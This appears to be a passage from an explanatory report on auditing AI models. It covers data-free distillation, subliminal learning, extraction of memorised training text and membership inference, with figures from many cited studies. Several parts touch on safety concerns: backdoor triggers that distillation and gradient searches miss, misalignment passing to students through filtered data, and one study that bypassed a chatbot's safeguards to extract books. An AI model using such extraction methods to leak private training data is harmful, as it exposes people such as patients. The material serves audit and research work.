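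The other main approach trains a generator to turn random numbers z into images, as in the Revealer attack, but without any real photographs. Shao, Zhang and Wang (2023), in *Conditional Pseudo-Supervised Contrast for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation*, describe it as a contest, which in its basic form is:

min_S max_G E[ D( T(G(z)), S(G(z)) ) ]

D measures the disagreement between teacher and student. One step adjusts the generator G to increase it, and the next adjusts the student S to reduce it. Generators that use only the teacher's outputs tend to produce unrealistic images and can end up producing only a narrow range of them, so many methods also add the batch-normalisation term. *Large-Scale Generative Data-Free Distillation* (2020) describes one such method, whose students reached 95.02 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 77.02 per cent on the harder CIFAR-100, slightly better than students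 trained on the real images.

### How close the students come

More recent work uses larger images and newer architectures. Vision transformers and ConvNeXt models normalise each image separately and store no running averages for DeepInversion's second term to match. *Beyond Statistical Priors* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared existing methods with its own, UniDFKD, on several kinds of teacher. ImageNet-100 contains larger photographs in 100 classes.

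| Dataset and teacher | Teacher | Student trained on real data | Student, DeepInversion | Student, UniDFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet (batch normalisation) | 95.70% | 95.20% | 89.69% | 95.33% |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet (batch normalisation) | 85.92% | 84.72% | 55.98% | 83.08% |
| ImageNet-100, ConvNeXt | 88.98% | 86.27% | 19.36% | 83.40% |
| ImageNet-100, vision transformer | 85.06% | 83.20% | 3.60% | 71.16% |

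He and colleagues also tested which of the stored statistics matter. Matching only the statistics from the deepest block of layers worked almost as well as matching all of them, while matching those from the early blocks helped little. Early layers respond mostly to textures and deep layers to the features that distinguish classes, so the useful statistics seem to be those that describe the content of the classes.

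UniDFKD replaces the missing statistics with outside knowledge. A language model writes 200 captions for each class from the class name alone, and these captions guide the generator. The method also assumes that the main object usually sits near the centre of a picture. In one CIFAR-10 test with vision transformers, removing the captions reduced accuracy only from 93.91 to 92.69 per cent. Still, a detail in a generated image may come from a caption and have no connection with the teacher's training photographs.

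### Distilling without the weights

Two methods from 2026 need only the teacher's outputs. Mukherjee and colleagues' ZOPGA-KD uses the teacher's score for every class. It starts from smooth patches of colour and changes them until the teacher is 99.9 per cent sure of the chosen class, or until 2,000 steps have passed. Without the weights, it has to estimate the gradient:

ĝ = (1/q) Σᵢ [ J(x + σuᵢ) − J(x) ] / σ · uᵢ

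J(x) is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher gives to the chosen class. The method nudges the image by a small amount σ in each of q random directions uᵢ and measures the change in J. With q set to 8, each step takes nine queries. An auditor with the weights could compute the exact gradient in one backward pass.

On CIFAR-10, ZOPGA-KD used 40,000 synthetic images to train a student to 87.97 per cent accuracy from a teacher with 95.31 per cent accuracy. Making the images took 36 million queries, about 900 per image, and training the student took another 8 million. Using 200,000 images raised the student's accuracy to 91.32 per cent, still below the 93.31 per cent that a white-box method reached. With a smaller type of network, though, ZOPGA-KD beat both white-box methods that Mukherjee and colleagues compared it with.

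Vo and colleagues' method, DIP-KD, uses only the teacher's top class for each image. It makes its starting images without consulting the teacher, by mixing coarse and fine noise, warping the result and blending pieces of different images. It then trains a preliminary student on the teacher's labels, uses that student to make the images more distinct from one another, and trains the final student on the outputs of both the teacher and the preliminary student. The final student scored 83.41 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with the teacher's 95.21. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100 (52.85 against 78.36 per cent) and on a set of blood-cell images (73.98 against 98.19). On CIFAR-10, the preliminary student reached about 78 per cent with the labels as its only information from the teacher.

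White-box access gives an auditor the stored statistics as well as exact gradients. *Seeing the Whole Picture* (2025) selects outside images for distillation whose features come closest to the stored means and variances. An auditor could use the same comparison to rank collections of images that might have been in the training data. A close match would be circumstantial evidence at best, because scans from two hospitals may have very similar statistics. Language models generally offer no equivalent, because their normalisation stores no running averages.

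### Language models

Text consists of separate tokens, so researchers can't adjust it by tiny amounts as they can pixels. But a language model can act as a teacher by generating text for a student model to learn from. In hard distillation, the student trains on that text as ordinary data. In soft distillation, it learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every token. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text itself and learns to match the teacher's probabilities on it.

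In *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the data-free approach to models that start with fully masked text and fill in the blanks over several steps, rather than writing from left to right. They distilled MDLM, a teacher with 110 million weights, into a student with 10.5 million, and Dream, a teacher with 7 billion, into a student with 93 million. They judged the students by perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the generated text, so lower is better.

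More text from the teacher did not always help. The perplexity of Dream's student worsened from 25.23 with 300 million tokens to 44.48 with 500 million. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training and generation. The student trains on the teacher's finished texts with some tokens masked, but it generates text by continuing from its own partial drafts. They prove that a student can match the teacher perfectly on every partial text used in training and still generate text almost entirely unlike the real data. Suppose every real text is either all As or all Bs. A student that fills several blanks at once, choosing each letter independently, will often produce a mixture, and its training contained no examples of how to continue from one.

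When Sun and colleagues also trained the students on their own drafts, perplexity fell to 24.75 for MDLM's student, better than its teacher's 27.04, and to 19.83 for Dream's student, whose teacher scored 12.07. But Dream's student still scored close to chance on two tests of ability, with 27 per cent on HellaSwag, which has four options per question, and 49 per cent on Winogrande, which has two. An auditor who used the fluency of a student's text to judge how much of the teacher's skill had been recovered could be badly wrong.

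### Less memorisation in the student

A student can also imitate its teacher without retaining the same training examples. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion weights on a million passages from the web. They trained two models with 1.4 billion weights each on the same passages, one in the ordinary way and the other to match the teacher's probabilities. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given the passage's first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly.

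The teacher had memorised 0.33 per cent of the passages, the ordinary small model 0.17 per cent and the student 0.07 per cent. The student still predicted new text slightly better than the ordinary small model. It reproduced only 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the ordinary model had not. Almost everything else it memorised was highly predictable text that the other two models had also memorised. Borkar and colleagues think the student memorised less because of the loss used to train it. Ordinary training pushes a model to assign high probability to the exact next token, even in a passage that it is too small to predict well, whereas distillation lets it remain uncertain.

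They also tried hard distillation, giving the teacher the first 50 tokens of each passage and training a student on its continuations. The overall rate of memorisation was the same, but the student reproduced 50 rather than 18 of the passages that only the teacher had memorised.

All of these students trained on at least the openings of the real passages, so none of them was data-free. A student that trains only on the teacher's text can learn a real passage only if the teacher generates it. Making a teacher output memorised text and then training a student on it is closer to extraction than to ordinary distillation. If the company with the medical chatbot published only a distilled version, an auditor would probably find fewer patients' messages in it than in the original. Failing to find a message in the distilled version would therefore be weak evidence that the original hadn't memorised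 it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Students can also acquire traits that their training data does not appear to contain. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

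*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that code and reasoning traces can carry traits too, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) lists misalignment among the traits that students have inherited from filtered data. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), Cloud and colleagues did not observe the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models. Their theoretical explanation depends on the two models starting with the same weights. In that case, training one on the other's outputs tends to move its weights in the same direction as the other's, whatever the outputs are about, and this can change its answers to unrelated questions.

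Later work found that a preference can pass from teacher to student even when the two do not start from the same model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small models on numbers generated by teachers with a favourite animal and compared them with control students, whose teachers had no such preference. When teacher and student started from the same model, 97 per cent of the students gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points among them. When the two models had different initial weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, 19 per cent did so, with a median increase of 0.8 points among them. A shared starting point therefore made a large difference when students learned from numbers, but it gave no consistent advantage in on-policy distillation.

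Part of the signal can be quite simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched them only in how often each number came first. This preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in one family of models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in another. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student mainly learns a steering vector, a fixed shift in its activations that pushes its answers towards the trait.

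The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves. The fine-tuned model mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers under the system prompt used in fine-tuning, but in only 12.9 per cent with no system prompt, compared with 8.9 per cent before fine-tuning. They found no effect when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter. Tang and colleagues found one with full fine-tuning, though in a much smaller model, so the title of Nief and colleagues' paper is too strong.

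Because of subliminal learning, if the medical chatbot had learned from conversations generated by another model, an auditor could recover every conversation and still find nothing in the text that explains an inherited bias. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* proposes looking at the weights instead. One teacher generates datasets for several different tasks, and the auditor fine-tunes the same base model separately on each and looks for what the weight changes have in common. The changes that carry the trait should be nearly the same across tasks, unlike the changes needed for the tasks themselves. The auditor doesn't have to guess the trait in advance, but needs the base model and access to the teacher.

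### What an auditor can infer from a student

An auditor who holds the weights can run the original model, so a student reveals little more about the model's abilities. A student is more useful to an auditor with only black-box access, who could inspect the student's weights and activations. But the student may reach the same answers through different internal computations, so the auditor would need to check any findings against the original model's behaviour.

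Distillation is particularly weak at recovering rare behaviour because it minimises an average over the synthetic inputs. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one input in a million, a student that ignores it can still match the teacher on the other 999,999. If the trigger appears in none of them, the teacher's outputs may give the student no information about it. A generator that searches for inputs on which the student and teacher disagree could in principle find the trigger, but it relies on gradients, and the gradient-based searches that Hughes and colleagues tested on language models never found the triggers. Distillation may also remove unwanted behaviour, as Lee and colleagues found in a 2025 study cited by Borkar and colleagues. An auditor should therefore not treat a harmless student as evidence of a harmless teacher. A misbehaving student is more informative, provided that a control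 student distilled from a clean teacher does not misbehave in the same way.

The synthetic inputs are weak evidence about the training data, although they can contain traces of it. For example, DeepInversion reproduced the black square that Wen and colleagues had put in their training images. But students can also learn from noise, or from pictures based on captions that another model wrote. If the medical chatbot generates a message from a 54-year-old woman with chest pain, it may be repeating a real patient's words or producing a plausible new message, and a student could learn from either. The auditor would need evidence from outside the distillation process, such as the original message, to tell which.

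## How much training text can be extracted from a language model?

Researchers have extracted an entire novel from one open-weight model, but almost none of it from another model that had also trained on it. How much an auditor can recover depends on the model, the text, and whether the auditor already has a copy of the text. An auditor who has a copy can compute the probability the model assigns to it, while one who doesn't must generate text with the model and work out which parts came from the training data.

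### Why models memorise

For most text, a model can learn to predict the next token from general patterns, such as grammar or the usual form of a medical letter. But when a passage is repeated in the training data, each appearance pushes the weights towards predicting that exact passage. Models also memorise some passages that appear only once, so repetition doesn't fully explain memorisation. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) say that the reasons are not fully understood.

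In an influential early demonstration in 2021, Carlini and colleagues used only black-box access to extract hundreds of word-for-word training sequences, some of them rare and sensitive, according to Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues showed that extraction increases with model size and with the number of times a text appears in the training data. Nasr and colleagues, in work first released the same year, extracted memorised text from deployed commercial systems as well as open models.

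In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) measured how repetition affects memorisation by giving models 32 tokens of a training passage and comparing their continuations with the next 64 tokens of the passage. Memorisation rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of repetitions, so going from 10 copies to 100 made about as much difference as going from 1 to 10. Simple text, which they identified by how well it compresses, needed fewer repetitions to be memorised than complex text.

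Larger models also memorise more. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of Llama 2 on *The Great Gatsby*. Counting near-exact matches, they found 240 extractable sequences in the model with 7 billion weights, 535 in the one with 13 billion and 4,324 in the one with 70 billion.

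Longer prompts can extract more of what a model has memorised. In the 2025 study of books, researchers prompted Llama 3.1 70B with text from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. With 50-token prompts, they could extract passages covering about 12.5 per cent of the book, and with 800-token prompts, nearly 80 per cent. An auditor can only use longer prompts if they already have more of the text.

### Testing for a text the auditor has

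Suppose a clinic suspects that the hypothetical medical chatbot learned from one of its letters. The auditor could give the model the start of the letter and see whether it writes the rest. But a model chooses its words partly at random, so one attempt might miss a continuation that would have appeared on the next. An auditor with the weights can instead compute the probability of the real continuation directly. If the prompt is the first 50 tokens and the continuation is the next 50, this is:

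p = f(t₅₁ | t₁, …, t₅₀) × f(t₅₂ | t₁, …, t₅₁) × … × f(t₁₀₀ | t₁, …, t₉₉)

As in the training loss, f is the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next. The auditor gets all 50 factors by running the model once over the passage, without generating anything.

If every factor is 0.9, p is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. Someone who ran the prompt repeatedly would need 1/p attempts on average, or about 194, to see the exact continuation once. If every factor is 0.98, p is about 0.36 and the average falls to fewer than three attempts. To have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, the number of attempts n must satisfy:

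1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.95, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − p)

That gives 580 attempts if each token has a probability of 0.9, and 7 if each has a probability of 0.98. The 2025 study found that Llama 1 30B had a 0.352 probability of producing a real quotation from *The Great Gatsby* on each attempt, so extracting it would take 2.84 attempts on average.

Cooper and colleagues counted a continuation as extracted if p was at least 0.001, which requires a typical factor of about 0.87. They limited sampling to the model's 40 most probable tokens at each step. They did not know how developers had divided the books for training, so they computed p for a 100-token window at the start of a book, then moved the window forward 10 characters at a time and recomputed p until they reached the end. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, which gives about 27,000 overlapping windows. The book's coverage is the share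 of its characters that fall within at least one extracted continuation.

They applied this to 14 models and 200 books from Books3, a torrented collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They picked 100 of the books at random and chose the others deliberately, including popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. They could extract only about 0.6 per cent of a random sample of Books3 passages from Llama 3.1 70B. But the model had memorised almost all of *1984* and of the first Harry Potter book, with coverage of about 96.3 per cent for the Harry Potter book.

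The table gives coverage at stricter thresholds for Harry Potter and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. All three models had trained on Books3.

| Model | Book | p at least 1% | p at least 10% | p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
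| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

The two Llama models have nearly the same number of weights, so size does not explain the difference between them. Newer Llama models generally memorised more than older ones of similar size. Memorisation also varied between companies' models, with coverage of *The Alchemist* at about 49.1 per cent in Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8 per cent in Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9 per cent in DeepSeek V1 67B. It is unknown whether the last two were trained on Books3. An author who wants to know about one book can therefore learn almost nothing from a model's average extraction rate.

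Popular books may be easier to extract partly because other sources quote or copy them. As a check, the researchers tried to extract a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates from Phi 4, a model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books. They succeeded in only four small areas, which contained widely copied quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Extracting a passage is good evidence that it was somewhere in the training data, but the developer may never have used the book where the auditor found it.

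Extracting a book in this way requires the auditor to supply at least half of it as prompts. To see whether a model could produce a book by itself, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of Harry Potter, stopping after the "D" of "Dursley". The model generated 50 tokens at a time, and after a while its own output was the only context it had. At each step, beam search followed several possible continuations and kept the most probable. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the researchers added the next chapter heading. The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in formatting.

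This was an extreme case, and the researchers chose it because their earlier measurements suggested extraction would work. Extraction is not limited to open-weight models. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports near-complete copies of some books from a commercial chatbot after the researchers bypassed its safeguards.

### Ruling out predictable text

A model can produce a training passage without having memorised it if the passage is short or predictable enough. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a recent paper, reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this figure is invalid because it counts matches as short as five words. The usual minimum in the field is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The original experiment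 generated about 100 times as much text as each book contained and counted matches anywhere in the book. Its prompts were detailed summaries that could give away some of the wording. Cooper accepts the experiment's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as genuine extraction.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested how the length of the generated text affects measurements of extraction in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, and 5,000 from articles that appeared after its training ended. Given the 50 tokens before each passage, the model correctly generated the next 10 tokens for 7.54 per cent of the training passages and about 1.8 per cent of the later ones, which it could not have memorised. About a quarter of the apparent extractions could therefore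 be explained by the text being predictable. With 50-token continuations, the model reproduced 0.74 per cent of the training passages and just one of the later ones, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

A later study compared each book with a newer one by the same author. The threshold for the older book was the probability of the most likely 50-token continuation in the newer book, excluding quotations from older works. For Llama 3.1 70B, these thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, far below the earlier study's threshold of 0.001. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3 per cent of the book was in passages that would almost certainly appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. A continuation with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to be almost certain to appear.

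An auditor with the weights can therefore detect memorised passages that no user could realistically extract. These passages matter much more to an auditor studying what the weights retain than to one studying what the public is likely to see. Lemley and Cooper (2026) note in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that US courts have not yet confronted the separate legal question of whether such passages make the weights a copy of the book.

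The method requires comparable text that the model has never seen. This is easy for a clinic, which could use letters it wrote after the chatbot's release. It is harder for the Sherlock Holmes stories, because Arthur Conan Doyle wrote all of them long before the model was trained.

### Finding text the auditor does not have

An auditor without a copy of the text can run the model and see what it writes. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, gave OLMo 3 32B only the marker that begins a document, and 41.4 per cent of its outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data. When they instead prompted OLMo 3 and two smaller models with everyday sentences, fewer than 1 per cent of outputs did.

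Much of this text would be of little interest to an auditor. The researchers inspected 100 matching outputs from OLMo 3, and 72 were coding exercises or other code. They could identify the matches because they had the entire training corpus. Even with the corpus, they needed at least 60,000 hours of processor time to build a searchable index, which took up 52 terabytes.

A chat template can steer a model towards its fine-tuning data. The template's markers usually enter training only during fine-tuning, so the model associates them with fine-tuning examples. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo 2 13B the opening of the template, up to where a user's message would start. The model then wrote a user's message itself, and often a reply. The researchers generated a million outputs this way and compared them with the 939,000 examples in the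 model's supervised fine-tuning dataset.

The number of matching outputs depended heavily on the method of comparison. String comparison scores two texts by how many edits are needed to turn one into the other. Identical texts score 1, and a common threshold for a near-copy is 0.9. Barbero and colleagues found hardly any matches by this standard, and turned to an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They set the threshold for a match at 0.95 after looking at examples with different scores.

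In one case, OLMo 2 reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic question from its training data with the same correct answer but different wrong answers. The two versions scored 0.699 on string similarity and 0.986 on embedding similarity. Barbero and colleagues conservatively estimate that string comparison would have missed at least 90% of the data they could extract.

Barbero and colleagues also tested Open-Reasoner-Zero, which learned to answer mathematical questions by reinforcement learning. This method rewards a model for correct answers and does not directly train it to predict the questions, but the model still generated some of the training questions word for word. The probability of some questions rose from about 10⁻¹¹ before this training to 10⁻⁵ after it, and the researchers do not know why.

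The extracted text was also useful for training. The researchers filtered the outputs from OLMo 2 and fine-tuned a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 of them. It scored 78.5 per cent on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, compared with 73.8 per cent for a model fine-tuned on the original data. It did worse than that model on a harder mathematics test (17.1 per cent against 20.8) and on a test of following instructions (50.3 against 66.2). A similar experiment with reinforcement learning recovered most of the original performance on four mathematics tests. These results show that the extracted text can partly replace the original data in training but, as with data-free distillation, they do not show that the outputs were real training examples.

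Barbero and colleagues could confirm their matches only because the developers of both models had published the datasets. An auditor who used the same prompt on the medical chatbot might get a million plausible conversations but would have no database of real ones to check them against.

### Memorisation or generalisation?

A high similarity score does not prove that a model memorised the matching example. A model that has seen thousands of arithmetic questions can write new ones, and with 939,000 fine-tuning examples to compare them with, some will closely resemble a real one. Even without the chat template, when OLMo 2 received only the marker that begins a text, the average similarity between an output and its closest fine-tuning example was 0.857, compared with 0.892 with the template. Barbero and colleagues did not test a similar model that had never seen the fine-tuning data, so it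 is unclear how many matches above 0.95 such a model would have produced.

Some examples contain better evidence than the score. The arithmetic question came with a worked solution in which the exponents had lost their formatting, so 6⁴ appeared as 64. The generated version contained the same errors. A model that had learned only how to write arithmetic questions would be unlikely to make the same mistakes in the same places.

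The researchers also used a deliberately broad definition of memorisation, which includes the data's patterns and templates. This makes sense for a company worried that a competitor could copy the value of its dataset. It would be misleading in a privacy investigation, where a message that resembles a patient's is very different from the message itself.

In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) prompted OLMo 3 32B with the openings of functions from a dataset used late in its training. As a reference model, they gave the same prompts to a version saved before that stage. On one set of Python functions, the later model produced a near-exact copy in 1.6 per cent of cases and the earlier one in 1.2 per cent. Only 0.5 per cent of the functions were nearly copied by the later model alone.

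Meeus and colleagues then looked for code that behaved like the original but was written differently. They had a coding agent run both versions on a range of inputs and compare the results. Depending on the programming language, the later model reproduced the behaviour of 1.0 to 3.4 per cent of functions with little overlap in wording, while the earlier model failed to do so. Models can therefore leak the substance of their training data without its wording, even after a correction for what a similar model would have produced anyway. Embedding scores were an imprecise way to find these cases. With false alarms limited to 1 per cent, the best language model judge caught 68 per cent of the functions that had passed the tests, and the embedding methods caught far fewer.

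A reference model does not settle every case. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that the later training may have made their model a better programmer overall, which would account for some of the difference. Near-duplicates cause another problem. In an experiment with small datasets, *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing a sequence from training made less difference the more near-duplicates it had. If fifty patients had described their symptoms in almost the same words, the chatbot might reproduce the description without depending on any one patient's version.

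The base model is an obvious reference for a fine-tuned model. If the base model gives a high probability to a message that the chatbot generated, the message is weak evidence about the fine-tuning data. If the base model gives it a low probability, the chatbot may have memorised the message or only learned how patients tend to write.

### What extraction misses

The amount of text an auditor extracts is a lower bound on what the model has memorised, because each method misses some of it. A test that requires an exact match can exclude a passage because of a one-space difference next to a dash. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk* reports that OLMo 2 32B exactly reproduced 0.61 per cent of a sample of Wikipedia passages when it always chose the most probable next token. Counting every passage that the model had a probability of at least 0.001 of reproducing exactly raised the figure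 to 1.42 per cent, and allowing up to five changed tokens raised it to 2.57 per cent. For one sentence from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14 per cent chance of producing the exact text and at least a 72 per cent chance of producing something very close.

Some memorised text does not appear under the usual tests. Duan and colleagues followed complex passages that models had been trained on only once, early in training. Some passages seemed to be absent at one point and came back later without further training on them. Adding random noise to the weights could also bring passages back. An auditor who tests only the unmodified final weights may wrongly conclude that such a passage is gone.

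The extracted text is also a biased sample. Repeated and simple passages are the easiest to extract, so the medical chatbot would be more likely to reproduce a standard warning about when to call an ambulance than one patient's account of an unusual illness. The prompt biases the sample too. Barbero and colleagues' retrained model probably scored low on following instructions because their method had produced too few instruction-following examples. The extracted examples were also shorter than the originals.

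Text that appears only once in the training data can also be extracted. Barmina and colleagues ran Comma, a model with 7 billion weights, without a prompt, and 6.6 per cent of its outputs contained a passage of at least 50 tokens that occurred only once in the training data. They could identify those passages by searching the training data. An auditor with only the weights could not use that search to separate them from the rest of the model's output.

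## Can an auditor prove that a particular document was used in training?

An auditor can rarely prove that a model trained on one ordinary document, especially if it appeared in the data only once. Proof is more realistic for a large collection of documents, or for a document in which the owner hid a random string before the developer collected it.

The usual statistical test for whether a document was used in training is membership inference. Researchers call the training examples members and all other examples non-members. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tried the test on classifiers built with commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of their datasets contained hospital discharge records, for which a positive result can itself breach privacy by revealing that the person was a patient.

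### From a loss to a likelihood ratio

The simplest test computes the model's loss on a document x and flags the document if

ℓ(θ; x) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the auditor chooses. Training lowers the loss on members, but predictable text also has a low loss. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10 and ran this test on both halves. It was right about 60 per cent of the images, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But of the 1 per cent of images with the lowest losses, which should have been the safest accusations, only 48 per cent were members.

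Calibration corrects for predictability by using a reference model that did not train on the document:

s(x) = ℓ(θ_ref; x) − ℓ(θ; x)

Suppose one of a clinic's letters has a loss of 0.8 per token under the medical chatbot and 0.9 under its base model, while another has 1.2 under the chatbot and 1.9 under the base model. The second letter is more likely to have been used in training because its loss fell by 0.7 rather than 0.1, even though the first letter has the lower loss under the chatbot. Auditors without a comparison model like this can use rougher corrections, such as comparing the loss with the size of the text after compression.

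A single reference model does not show how much the loss on x varies between training runs. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced, uses many reference models, some trained on datasets that include x and some on datasets that don't. The attacker records each model's loss on x, fits a normal distribution to each group and computes

Λ(x) = p_in(ℓ(θ; x)) / p_out(ℓ(θ; x))

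The numerator of the ratio is the probability density of the audited model's loss if it trained on x, and the denominator is the density if it did not. Suppose the losses average 2.0 for models trained with the letter and 2.2 for models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the chatbot's loss is 2.0, the ratio is e², or about 7.4. If it is 2.1, the ratio is 1, which is no evidence either way. At low false-positive rates, LiRA found about ten times as many training examples as earlier attacks.

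### How many accusations are false

The true-positive rate is the share of members that a test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 candidate documents, of which 1 per cent are members, and the test catches 10 per cent of members with a 1 per cent false-positive rate. It flags 10 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so only 10 of the 109 flagged documents, about 9 per cent, are members. In general,

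share of flagged documents that are members = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of candidates that are members, T is the true-positive rate and F is the false-positive rate. If half the candidates were members, the same test would be right about 91 per cent of the documents it flagged. An auditor usually does not know π. To be right 90 per cent of the time when π is 1 per cent, this test would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01 per cent.

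*Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports improving the true-positive rate by over 25 per cent at low false-positive rates. In the example, identifying a quarter more training documents would raise the share of accusations that are correct only from 9 to 11 per cent.

Many papers instead report the AUC, which is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The AUC averages over all thresholds, including those that flag half of all non-members, so a test can have a respectable AUC and still be useless for accusations.

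### Results on language models

LiRA is expensive because each reference model requires its own training run. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of the GPT-2 design on C4, a collection of web text. For each attack, they trained models on random halves of a pool of up to 100 million examples and used 128 of them as references. These are the AUCs for models that saw each example once:

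| Weights (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

More passes over the data made training documents easier to identify. In one run of the 140-million-weight model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Documents used for fine-tuning may therefore be easier to identify if the developer makes several passes over them.

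Of the 1,000 examples that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the 140-million-weight model's training data, 713 were in it. None of them was practical to extract. The easiest would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success.

An outside auditor could not repeat this experiment, because the researchers drew the reference models' training sets from the same pool as the target model's. Even with that advantage, they did not reach an AUC of 0.7 under ordinary training conditions.

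Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closer to a real developer's training run. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, but replaced a small part of the data with their own documents. They had matched these documents in pairs by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to insert. The model from the developer's original run, trained on the same data in the same order apart from the substitutions, was a nearly perfect reference model.

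In 85 per cent of 4,832 pairs of documents new to the model, the inserted document, which the model saw once, gained more probability than its partner. The AUC was 0.767. But at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the test caught only 3.8 per cent of inserted documents, or 8.8 per cent after adjusting for how noisy each document's score was. Without a reference model, no test caught more than 1.6 per cent.

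When the researchers set a separate threshold for each type of document, the unadjusted test caught 52 per cent of posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, but only 5.5 per cent of scientific papers from arXiv. Detection of arXiv papers rose to 41 per cent when the model trained on four copies and 79 per cent when it trained on eight, though these estimates rest on only about 100 pairs each. Later training to make the model a better assistant left 89 per cent of the average effect in place.

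### When the comparison is unfair

Documents written after a model's release cannot have been in its training data, so they are an obvious choice for measuring a false-positive rate, but they also differ from older documents in other ways. One popular test set, WikiMIA, uses Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as "members" (documents used in training) and pages from 2023 onwards as "non-members". In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) trained a classifier to separate the two groups by their words alone, without using a language model. It identified 94.7 per cent of members with a 5 per cent false-positive rate, while the best published attack identified 43.2 per cent. They found similar flaws in seven other test sets. Even documents written a month apart differed. ArXiv papers from March 2023 were about 25 times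 as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a marker used in submissions to one conference.

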